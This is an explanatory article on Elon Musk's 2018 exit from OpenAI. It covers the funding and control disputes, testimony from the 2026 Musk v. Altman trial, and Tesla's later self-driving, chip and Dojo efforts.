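# Elon Musk's February 2018 exit from OpenAI and his plan to build AGI at Tesla

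## Why did Musk leave OpenAI?

Elon Musk, who runs the electric car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI, the AI laboratory that later made ChatGPT. In February 2018 he left its board and told its staff that he would pursue advanced AI inside Tesla. Five years later he founded a separate AI company, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of enriching themselves from a charity he had paid for.

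Most of what the public knows about the departure comes from that quarrel. OpenAI published batches of old emails in its defence. The lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, went before a jury in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, and the founders testified under oath. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the trial exhibits by number. The messages from 2017 and 2018 are better evidence than anything either side has said since, because the people writing them were not yet trying to win a lawsuit.

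### A counterweight to Google

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever were among the other founders. The goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" that can outperform them at most economically valuable work.

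Musk's motive was fear of Google, which had owned the AI laboratory DeepMind since 2014. He suggested naming OpenAI "Freemind", in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he told Sutskever that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. His account has stayed the same. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he told *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's hold on the field.

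Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not, according to an email OpenAI (2024) published that March. Musk later testified that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

*Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) dates these gifts between December 2015 and May 2017, while The Star's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that he stopped funding OpenAI in 2020. Both can be right because the total included quarterly donations and rent for OpenAI's offices, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall,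 counted $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017 in an August 2017 email. Three more years of rent at $175,000 a month would account for nearly all the rest of the total.

In late 2017, OpenAI depended on Musk's money and was about to need far more. Brockman noted at the time Musk's complaint that he was supplying 70% of the cash. OpenAI says it raised more than $90 million from other donors over the life of the nonprofit.

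### The price of compute

Musk left OpenAI because of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and the program kept improving as the researchers gave it more machines. In June 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He added that the cluster of machines a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger. Musk replied that they should find the cheapest way to keep compute from limiting them.

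On 12 July Sutskever followed with an email that amounted to a budget, which OpenAI published in full in a December timeline (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and use a bigger model if an experiment is shorter. He concluded that hardware limits what anyone can discover, and that "if our computers are too slow, no amount of cleverness will result in AGI."

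OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI computing. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run for the first year. He also wanted to grow the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. After that, hardware spending would have to rise exponentially each year, though he thought AGI was possible with less than $10 billion in total hardware spending.

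A generous donor could have funded the first step, which required $12 million, less than Musk had given in 2016. The last step required $10 billion, which was beyond such a donor's reach and more than 250 times everything Musk ever gave OpenAI. Sutskever told him that funding was the biggest part of the plan outside their control.

None of the four founders seems to have argued in the summer of 2017 that OpenAI could rely on donations alone. Musk had doubted the nonprofit form even before OpenAI opened. In November 2015 he wrote that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better, and in December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the nonprofit might have been a mistake because it lacked urgency. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting on 13 July 2017, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right at the start but might not be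 any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. "This is the triggering event," Musk wrote that night, and the founders began negotiating over a for-profit company.

### Who would control the company

Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, sent him a summary of Brockman and Sutskever's position that August. They would accept Musk giving the company little time and having little control, or giving it a lot of time and having a lot of control, but not giving it little time and having a lot of control. They treated it as non-negotiable that nobody would have absolute control of AGI and that power would be spread after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the individual founders. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

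Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026) covers Brockman's testimony about a meeting that same month. It began warmly. Musk had recently given Teslas to some of the staff, and Sutskever had painted a picture of one as a present for him. When the talk turned to shares, Musk said "I decline", got up so fast that Brockman thought he might hit him, took the painting and left, saying he would withhold new funding until they had settled matters. This account of the meeting is Brockman's, but a document supports the part about money. Later in August, Birchall told Musk that he had held off on the usual $5 million quarterly gift and asked whether to keep withholding it. Musk said yes. According to OpenAI's March 2024 post, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

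Bargaining resumed in September. Zilis reported that Musk sounded fairly fixed on owning between 50 and 60 percent. A table of proposed shareholdings from that month gives him 51.20%, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. Birchall forwarded the table and described it as Sutskever and Brockman's proposal, so at that stage they were offering Musk a majority.

In an email that OpenAI dates to 12 September, Musk wrote that he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats. This meant he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 members and perhaps 16. With 16 members, his four would make up a quarter of the board, the smallest share he was comfortable with.

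OpenAI's timeline and counterclaims both quote Musk's words about initial control but stop before his words about change. The timeline does print the whole email underneath, and the counterclaims do say that Musk wanted sole control "at least in the short term". Musk's promise was itself weak, because under his rules a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block a newcomer, and Musk would have appointed four, so his control would have shrunk quickly only if he or his appointees allowed it.

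Musk also wanted to be chief executive. To that end, Birchall registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. on 15 September as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

Brockman testified that Musk justified the majority stake by citing his business experience and his need for $80 billion to build a city on Mars. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk talked about his children controlling AGI when the founders discussed who would succeed him. At the trial, Musk said that he was the biggest backer and thought his shares should reflect that. He added that new investors would have diluted his holding, much as his stake in Tesla had fallen to around 15%.

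### The emails of 20 September 2017

Brockman and Sutskever were close to signing when they changed their minds. On 20 September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman for them both. He said they had been wrong to keep quiet about their worries for fear of losing their partners. The proposed structure, he wrote, gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but his conduct in the negotiation suggested otherwise. He had said, for instance, that he hated being a chief executive but had to be one so that everybody would know who was in charge. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship. Brockman and Sutskever shared that fear, and thought it foolish to build a company in which Musk could create one himself.

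In the email, they also raised a smaller worry about Tesla. Musk apparently meant to buy the chip company Cerebras through Tesla, and they pointed out that Tesla owed its shareholders the highest return, which was not OpenAI's mission. They also had doubts about Altman, asking why the CEO title mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motive.

Musk replied nine minutes later, according to the times printed in OpenAI's copy: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He wrote that they could either do something on their own or keep OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund it until they had firmly committed to stay. Otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. "Discussions are over," he wrote, adding in a second message that the earlier terms were no longer on offer. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

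Musk stayed on the board for another five months. According to OpenAI's 2026 post, he asked in October for two more board seats and for promises from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit or poach staff, and they never agreed. According to the same post, he began arguing a few weeks later that OpenAI should merge into Tesla. Brockman's private notes from 6 November contain the line "the true answer is that we want him out". They also record that Altman wanted to keep Musk on the board, and that Brockman thought taking the nonprofit away from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

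### The emails of 31 January 2018

The founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. OpenAI says Musk endorsed the idea in mid-January. On 31 January he withdrew his support in an email that began, "OpenAI is on a path of certain failure relative to Google." He wrote that everyone involved in a coin offering would lose their credibility. The only paths he could think of were "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", perhaps both at once. He said expanding OpenAI would require far larger donations and adding "highly credible people" to its board, which he called very weak. He was also unhappy with the management. He said he would do much more if OpenAI fixed these problems, but otherwise his involvement would "drop to near zero" and he would publicly distance himself.

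The first remedy Musk listed in his 31 January email was a bigger OpenAI, still funded by donations, and he did not propose a merger. OpenAI's timeline, however, summarizes the email as Musk saying that "OpenAI was on a path for certain failure unless we merged into Tesla", and OpenAI's counterclaims join the same quotation to the Tesla plan. The merger language comes from another message, which OpenAI places in early February, when Musk forwarded a proposal by Tesla's Andrej Karpathy to attach OpenAI to Tesla and called Tesla "the only path" that could hope to rival Google. The summary therefore fairly describes Musk's position some days later, but not the 31 January email.

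Brockman replied that evening. He agreed that OpenAI had to change course, and chose the first of Musk's two paths, a major expansion. He reported that some people were willing to donate, that there was "very large appetite" for investing, and that Altman was working on a way to raise funds without a public offering. He also listed six candidates for the board. He proposed that OpenAI spend three years building its own AI chips, a massive data centre and the best software team in the field, and grow to about 900 people by the end of 2020. He wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit because its duty was to humanity. His reply addressed both of Musk's conditions for expanding OpenAI, though with plans and not yet with money, and Musk left within three weeks.

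### Two explanations

OpenAI maintains that Musk left because his co-founders refused to give him control. In its counterclaims, OpenAI says they rejected his demand to run the company and then his alternative proposal that Tesla absorb it, "so Musk quit". Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, and called the departure a boost to morale, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). A year before Musk sued, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI*, which drew on eight people familiar with the events, had already described a power struggle after Brockman and others opposed a takeover by Musk.

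Musk has given several reasons for leaving. The public reason in February 2018 was a possible conflict of interest, as Tesla was doing more and more AI. OpenAI announced that his departure would remove a future conflict, Fortune (2018) reported. A year later, he wrote on Twitter that Tesla had been competing with OpenAI for some of the same people and that he had disagreed with some of what OpenAI's team wanted to do. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (2019) quotes him from the same period on the "painfully large number" of engineering problems at his own companies. At the trial, he spoke of lost trust, testifying that his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed" and really wanted a for-profit in which they held as many of the shares as possible.

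The best evidence for Musk's side is an email he sent in November 2018 to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game company Valve, who had no part in the dispute. Musk wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI could muster the resources" to offset Google, and had decided to try through Tesla, which had billions of dollars in annual cash flow. This matches what he wrote on 31 January 2018, when he asked for neither shares nor the job of chief executive.

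OpenAI concedes much of this in its 2026 post. According to the post, Musk had decided by February 2018 that OpenAI could not raise enough money, and he turned to Tesla "for that reason". The refusal to give Musk control explains why the for-profit company failed in September 2017, but the shortage of money better explains why he left five months later. The two are connected, since the for-profit company was the founders' main plan for raising the money, and Musk had cut off his own large gifts even before it failed.

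OpenAI and Musk still dispute who was at fault for the failure. OpenAI blames Musk's insistence on control, while Musk blames his partners for backing out of terms they had proposed. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

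## What did Musk tell OpenAI's staff, and how do we know?

Musk explained his departure to OpenAI's staff at a meeting in February 2018. Some 50 or 60 people attended, nearly everyone who worked there. No recording, transcript or notes appear to be public, so the evidence is what people said about the meeting afterwards. The accounts agree that Musk gave Tesla as a reason for leaving, but they differ on whether he told the staff he meant to build AGI there and on how he answered when they asked about safety.

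### The public notice

OpenAI announced the departure on 20 February 2018, in a post welcoming new donors. OpenAI (2018) wrote that Musk would leave the board but would "continue to donate and advise the organization", and that his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict" because Tesla was becoming more focused on AI. OpenAI did not mention AGI or Musk competing with Google. The next day, *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) connected the conflict with Tesla's self-driving technology. OpenAI had not mentioned self-driving, but most readers probably assumed the same.

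The conflict was real. Tesla had already hired Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI to lead its self-driving work, as Semafor later pointed out, and in February 2019 Musk tweeted that the two organisations had been competing for some of the same people. But OpenAI's post did not mention the failed negotiation over a for-profit company, and it promised further donations from Musk although his usual quarterly gifts had stopped the summer before. The post shows the reason OpenAI was willing to give in public, but it is weak evidence of what Musk said in private.

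### What reporters heard before the lawsuit

Semafor described Musk's speech in its March 2023 article, five years after the meeting and a year before Musk sued. According to its unnamed sources, he spoke mainly about the possible conflict of interest, and most employees "didn't entirely buy the story". The same sources said Musk had told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI was fatally behind Google. Semafor did not report any plan to build AGI at Tesla.

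Semafor's account is valuable because nobody was yet preparing for trial, but it was not neutral. Musk was already attacking OpenAI on Twitter, and some of Semafor's sources may have wanted to answer him. They were also far off about how much Musk had given OpenAI. Semafor reported $100 million, a figure Musk himself was using at the time, but under oath he put it at $38 million.

The Tesla plan was in print by the end of 2023. In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 80 people, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) wrote that Musk quit when his co-founders resisted him and "said he would focus on his own AI work at Tesla". They wrote that he announced his departure to the staff in February 2018. Four people told them that Musk had earlier wanted to turn OpenAI into a commercial business that would join forces with Tesla and use supercomputers Tesla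 was developing. OpenAI therefore did not invent the Tesla plan to defend itself in court. However, Metz and colleagues did not say that Musk had described this work to the staff as AGI.

### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI published its own account in March 2024, in reply to Musk's first lawsuit. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other co-founders signed the post. They wrote that when Musk decided to leave, he put OpenAI's chances of success at zero and planned to create "an AGI competitor within Tesla". They added that he spoke to the team when he left in late February 2018 and encouraged them to find their own way to raise billions of dollars.

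The timeline OpenAI published that December gives a more precise date but a vaguer description of the plan. OpenAI wrote that Musk "hosted a goodbye all-hands with the team" on 20 February, the day of the public notice. He told them he would pursue "advanced AI research at Tesla", because he believed only Tesla could obtain the billions of dollars a year the work required. He also said OpenAI should pursue the path it saw to raising that much itself.

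"Advanced AI research" could mean something short of building an AGI competitor, such as improving self-driving. The two posts may also describe different conversations. In the March post, Musk's encouragement is the only remark that OpenAI clearly describes him making to the whole team. The co-founders mention an AGI competitor when describing his decision to leave, but they don't say whom he told. He could have been more open with them than with the staff.

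We have only OpenAI's word that Musk encouraged the staff to raise billions, and OpenAI had an interest in saying so, because he could less easily complain about the fundraising if he had urged it. Even if he did urge it, he may not have been endorsing a for-profit company. Three weeks earlier, his own idea for expanding OpenAI had been a large increase in donations.

### The trial

Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them breach the trust. He asked for up to $134 billion, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, and said shortly before the trial that the money should go to OpenAI's charity, not to him. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she would very likely follow it.

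The trial opened in late April 2026, and testimony on liability ended on 13 May. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, siding with the defence lawyers, who had argued that he knew about and supported the plans for a for-profit arm and sued only when OpenAI had become a strong competitor to xAI. Musk said in a social media post that he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

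The deadline made what Musk knew in 2018 important to both sides. According to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, he testified that his view of his co-founders went through three phases: excitement, then a loss of confidence, and finally, in late 2022, the thought that "these guys are betraying their promise". This timeline helped him, because he would have more time to sue if he had first noticed a betrayal in 2022. OpenAI could answer that it had sent him an advance copy of its March 2019 announcement of a for-profit arm. According to OpenAI, he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

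Musk presented himself in court as a defender of AI safety. He argued that AI could end up "killing us all" unless it stayed out of reach of people seeking to profit from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The farewell meeting was also useful to OpenAI because the jury might doubt that safety was why Musk sued if he had dismissed safety questions from OpenAI's own researchers as he left. The jurors decided the case on timing, so their verdict doesn't show whose memory of the meeting they believed.

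### What the witnesses remembered

Musk testified first and said little about the meeting. He said he had left the board to focus on SpaceX and Tesla. His lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had ever called an OpenAI employee a "jackass". According to the trial report carried by The Citizen, a Tanzanian newspaper, Musk answered that it was possible, that he did not yell at people, and that "sometimes you have to use language that gets people out of their comfort zone." Lopatto (2026), in *Behold, the Elon Musk jackass trophy*, reported a firmer answer, in which Musk denied the incident but said he might have used words like "Don't be a jackass."

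Brockman testified the following week about both a private conversation and the speech. In private, Musk told him there was "no hope — zero percent chance" at OpenAI and that he would start an AGI competitor within Tesla. The work would be secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it", according to The Verge's *Open AI's direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026). Brockman also testified that Musk had insisted on secrecy earlier, when he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla with a budget of a billion dollars a year.

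Brockman's account of the speech is similar. As summarised by Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Musk told the staff that OpenAI had no way forward and that he would pursue AGI at Tesla instead. When the staff asked questions, he said he would not work on safety and would focus on catching up with DeepMind, which drew a strong negative reaction. TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) reports that, according to Brockman, Musk said there was no point if "the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not".

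If Musk wanted to hide an AGI project from Tesla's shareholders, he would have taken a risk by announcing it to 50 or 60 people who were about to become his competitors. He may have been careless, or he may have spoken to the staff more vaguely than Brockman recalls. Brockman is the only source for the remark about shareholders, and he was a defendant with a stake in OpenAI worth $30 billion.

On 13 May, Joshua Achiam gave the fullest description of the meeting. He is now OpenAI's "chief futurist", but in February 2018 he was a safety researcher who had worked there full-time for about two months. By his account, Altman asked Musk a few questions and then opened the floor. Musk said that Tesla was about to speed up its AI work and would recruit engineers who might otherwise join OpenAI, which created a conflict. He also said that he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and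 wanted to go his own way to move faster.

Several safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race. Musk worried that DeepMind would reach AGI first and feared that whoever got there first might misuse it, according to The American Bazaar (2026). "It sounded like he wanted to race toward AGI," Achiam testified, as quoted by Lopatto and Field. He told Musk that this was unsafe. "We had a pretty tense exchange, and he snapped and called me a jackass," Achiam said. He said that at the next staff meeting, his colleagues Dario Amodei and David Luan gave him a small trophy with the back half of a golden donkey, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

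Achiam also had an interest in the outcome. On cross-examination he agreed that his OpenAI shares were worth more than $10 million. But in his account, as in the one Semafor's sources gave in 2023, Musk began with the conflict of interest. Achiam's account is also kinder to Musk than Brockman's, since it gives him a safety-related reason for hurrying. Achiam's phrase "it sounded like" suggests he was drawing a conclusion, which leaves open whether Musk told the room outright that he meant to race.

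OpenAI's lawyers brought the trophy to court, but Gonzalez Rogers would not let the jury see it unless Musk's side gave OpenAI a reason to introduce it. The trophy is the closest thing to physical evidence from the meeting. Amodei is also unlikely to have helped invent a story for OpenAI's benefit, since Metz and colleagues reported that he later tried to get the board to remove Altman, then left and founded the rival laboratory Anthropic. However, the date of the gift and the names of the givers come from Achiam.

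The trophy makes it very likely that Musk said "jackass" to Achiam in front of the staff, but colleagues could have ordered the same inscription whether he had said "you're a jackass" or "don't be a jackass". Musk conceded that he might have said the second, so the two men's accounts of this exchange are closer than the coverage of the trial made them seem.

### What Musk wrote at the time

Some of these memories can be checked against Musk's emails from 2018, which strongly support the claim that he had given up on OpenAI. In the early February message where he called Tesla the only path with any hope of rivaling Google, he wrote that even Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight was small: "It just isn't zero." He implied that OpenAI's chance on its own was zero, which is what Brockman remembers him saying a few weeks later.

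On 26 December, Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that without a dramatic change in "execution and resources", OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google. "Not 1%," he added. "I wish it were otherwise." He said that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX, and ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

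The December email may also have shaped OpenAI's account of February. Brockman's "zero percent chance" and the timeline's "billions per year" appear in it almost word for word, and people who have reread an email many times for a lawsuit can easily misremember its phrases as having been said ten months earlier. They also tend to forget its conditions. Musk gave OpenAI no chance unless its resources and execution changed dramatically, and its resources did change the following year, when Microsoft invested $1 billion.

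Relations had not broken down completely by then. Nine days before the email, Altman had sent Musk a friendly progress report that mentioned a possible deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Musk replied "Sounds good" and suggested meeting that Wednesday.

The evidence that Musk meant Tesla to take on DeepMind is nearly as good. In an autumn 2018 email to Gabe Newell, which became Exhibit 844 at the trial, he wrote about turning to Tesla to offset Google and explained why he had stopped believing in OpenAI. Newell had a particular reason to be interested, because he was one of the new donors OpenAI had welcomed in the notice of 20 February. Musk's explanation agrees with what his opponents later said about him.

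DeepMind's founders had set out to build AGI, so a serious rival would have had to attempt it too. "AGI at Tesla" is therefore a fair description of what Musk intended. It is less certain that he used the term in front of the staff, because that claim depends on Brockman's testimony and Achiam's impression.

Safety is the hardest part to settle. In his email of 31 January, Musk called for "immediate and dramatic action" to avoid falling behind Google and did not mention safety. Brockman did in his reply. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". Brockman had therefore made much the same objection to Musk in writing three weeks before Achiam objected to a race at the farewell meeting. This makes it more believable that the subject came up there, and that Musk had little patience left for it.

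But Brockman's reply also contains evidence in Musk's favour. He urged OpenAI to put real effort into safety "rather than the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions", so Musk had evidently complained that other laboratories' safety work was for show. This suggests that Musk cared about safety but thought caution was useless in a laboratory that was losing to a less careful rival. If he said the line about sheep and wolves, which only Brockman has reported, he was making the same argument to OpenAI's safety researchers, telling them that their work would not matter unless someone first caught up with Google.

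## How was Tesla meant to reach AGI, and what did it build?

Musk's plan for catching Google came largely from Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's self-driving research. On 31 January 2018, Karpathy sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford had 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the count to OpenAI's leaders with his warning of "certain failure", then asked Karpathy what he thought made sense. Shortly before midnight, Karpathy proposed using self-driving cars to fund AGI.

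### A rocket with two stages

Karpathy began with what DeepMind cost Google. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and he guessed it might by then be spending $500 million a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had earned about $20 billion in 2016, so it could fund DeepMind even if DeepMind never earned anything.

He suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient". The core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s, he wrote, and a competitor could copy a new idea almost as soon as someone published it, but scale was much harder to copy. By publishing its research, OpenAI might be helping Google for free, because Google could run the same ideas on far more machines.

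Karpathy thought a for-profit OpenAI would probably attract investors, but that building a product from scratch would take too long and distract the researchers. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". He compared the plan to a rocket whose first stage Tesla had already built: the Model 3's supply chain, onboard computer and permanent internet connection. The second stage would be full self-driving, which OpenAI's researchers would help finish in about two to three years. Tesla could then sell many more cars and trucks, which Karpathy thought could raise its value into the hundreds of billions of dollars, if his shorthand was in millions, and pay for AI research on Google's scale. He saw no other way to reach that scale within a decade.

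About four hours later, Musk forwarded the proposal to Sutskever and Brockman. He called it "exactly right" and said even Tesla had only a small chance. The Verge lists the exchange as Exhibit 749.

In this plan, self-driving would earn the money for separate research, which would have to produce the AGI. Karpathy did not argue that a self-driving car would be a step towards AGI. Musk later made the different argument that Tesla's cars and robots might themselves lead to AGI.

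The plan would also have distracted OpenAI's researchers, a drawback Karpathy didn't address. He rejected a new OpenAI product for that reason, yet he wanted the researchers to help with Tesla's product first. He could have answered that the distraction would be smaller because Tesla already had factories and customers. But according to OpenAI, Sutskever, Brockman, Karpathy and their colleague Scott Gray had already spent significant time on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after Musk asked early in 2017 for a team to help fix it.

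Tesla was not much of a cash cow in January 2018 either. It had lost almost $2 billion in 2017 and was struggling to build the Model 3 in quantity. Musk later said that at the worst point of that effort, Tesla was about a month from bankruptcy. But Tesla had investors who believed in it. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk boasted that he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week, and added, "have you seen that company's financials?"

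### The laboratory that never opened

Musk had started building an AI team at Tesla well before Karpathy's proposal. He hired Karpathy in June 2017, while still co-chair of OpenAI. In an email that The Verge lists among the exhibits, he predicted that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me" but said he had no choice. At the trial, he said Karpathy had already been leaving OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field. Bloomberg reported that when OpenAI's lawyer suggested that hiring from OpenAI conflicted with his duties as a director, Musk answered that "it's a free world" and that people should be able to work where they wanted.

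That autumn Musk tried to bring the rest of OpenAI into Tesla. Shivon Zilis, the go-between, testified that a seat on Tesla's board for Altman was "on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). Messages from Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, support her account. Teller told Altman that Musk "remains very open" to Altman joining the board as part of a merger, and that Musk would build a stronger AI team at Tesla however the talks ended. Altman testified that he heard "a lightweight threat" in this, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

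Brockman's notes of 6 November show how OpenAI's leaders reacted. Altman was willing to let Musk pursue AI inside Tesla, provided they could revisit the matter if it became "weirdly competitive", and hoped Musk might get AI hardware built there. Sutskever did not want Tesla to be OpenAI's only strategy. Brockman asked why they should accept a similar effort at Tesla at all. He wrote that they would have preferred a for-profit company of their own but preferred the nonprofit to Tesla.

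A draft announcement of a Tesla AI laboratory dates from the same month. One idea under discussion was to recruit Demis Hassabis from DeepMind. Tesla never launched the laboratory.

By February 2018 Musk was planning to hire on a smaller scale. In texts that became Exhibit 761, Zilis asked him whether to stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself. He told her to stay "close and friendly", but said they would "actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla". He expected more to follow without being recruited. Zilis said there was some chance of getting Sutskever, who had been "visibly devastated" when Musk left a video meeting. Musk saw "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force if I focus on Tesla AI".

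Musk was probably still a director when he wrote these messages. On 25 March Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send Altman a short note resigning as of 20 February. OPB reported that OpenAI's lawyers used messages like these to undermine his credibility. His plan to take a few of OpenAI's people does look bad when the public notice had promised that he would keep advising OpenAI.

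The idea of a laboratory was still under consideration at least a month after Musk left OpenAI. In the same March email, Zilis told him that Karpathy was drafting a possible press release on the "full-stack AI lab" theme they had discussed, and warned that it was "tricky messaging". Karpathy also had three candidates in mind, though she did not say where they worked. In April she wrote that she had moved most of her OpenAI hours to Tesla and Neuralink.

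Little seems to have come of the recruiting. Asked whether he had seriously recruited anyone from OpenAI to Tesla besides Karpathy, Musk testified, "I don't think so." Karpathy left Tesla in July 2022, after five years, and returned to OpenAI the following February. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk says he's increasing salaries for Tesla engineers*, reported that Musk was raising the engineers' pay because OpenAI kept trying to hire them.

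### Self-driving came late, and the money came first

Karpathy's forecast implied that self-driving cars would be working sometime between early 2020 and early 2021. Musk was at least as hopeful, telling investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers without a driver) on the road in 2020.

In October 2020 Tesla released a test version of its Full Self-Driving software to a small group of customers. The software could steer a car through city streets, but the driver had to watch it constantly and take over when it made a mistake. In early 2024 Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written driving rules with a neural network trained on video of people driving, which was close to the solution Karpathy had described. The change improved the software considerably, but Tesla still renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

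Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a small number of cars, each with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat. In January 2026, about five years after Karpathy's window ended, it started giving some rides there without an employee in the car. The software in customers' own cars still needed a driver to supervise it.

Alphabet, the company that Tesla's self-driving income was supposed to help Musk challenge, beat Tesla to carrying paying passengers without a driver, and did so within the window. Its subsidiary Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. By April 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Its cars used more expensive sensors and drove only in areas the company had mapped in detail, so they were not the mass-market product Karpathy wanted Tesla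 to sell.

Tesla became rich anyway. Its market value rose from about $60 billion when Karpathy wrote, passing $100 billion in January 2020 and $1 trillion in October 2021. Tesla made its first full-year profit in 2020 and earned $12.6 billion in 2022, mostly from cars that people drove themselves. Hopes for self-driving surely helped the share price, but the profits did not depend on self-driving.

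Karpathy was right that Tesla could reach an enormous value, but wrong about the second stage in his rocket analogy. By 2022 Tesla was earning many times what he thought DeepMind cost to run. It could have paid for an AGI laboratory of the size he had in mind in 2018, but it spent its AI budget on driving and robots.

### Chips, Dojo and Optimus

Chips were Tesla's clearest technical success. In April 2019 it presented a computer it had designed to run its self-driving software, to replace one built on Nvidia's chips. Tesla said the new computer could process 21 times as many camera images per second. Samsung made the chips, and in July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung for a later generation.

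But Musk had promised buyers that their cars already contained everything needed for full autonomy. In January 2025 he conceded that owners with the 2019 computer who had paid for Full Self-Driving would need a replacement. An in-car chip is also limited to running a neural network that Tesla has already trained. The training happens in data centres and needs far more compute. Sutskever's and Karpathy's arguments about AGI centred on large-scale training.

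Dojo, a supercomputer built from Tesla's own chips, was supposed to supply the computing power for training. Musk mentioned the project in 2019, and Tesla showed the first chip in August 2021. In 2023 he said Tesla would spend more than $1 billion on Dojo by the end of 2024. He shut it down in August 2025, calling the planned second version "an evolutionary dead end" because Tesla could also use its next in-car chips for training. In January 2026 he said Tesla would resume work on a third version.

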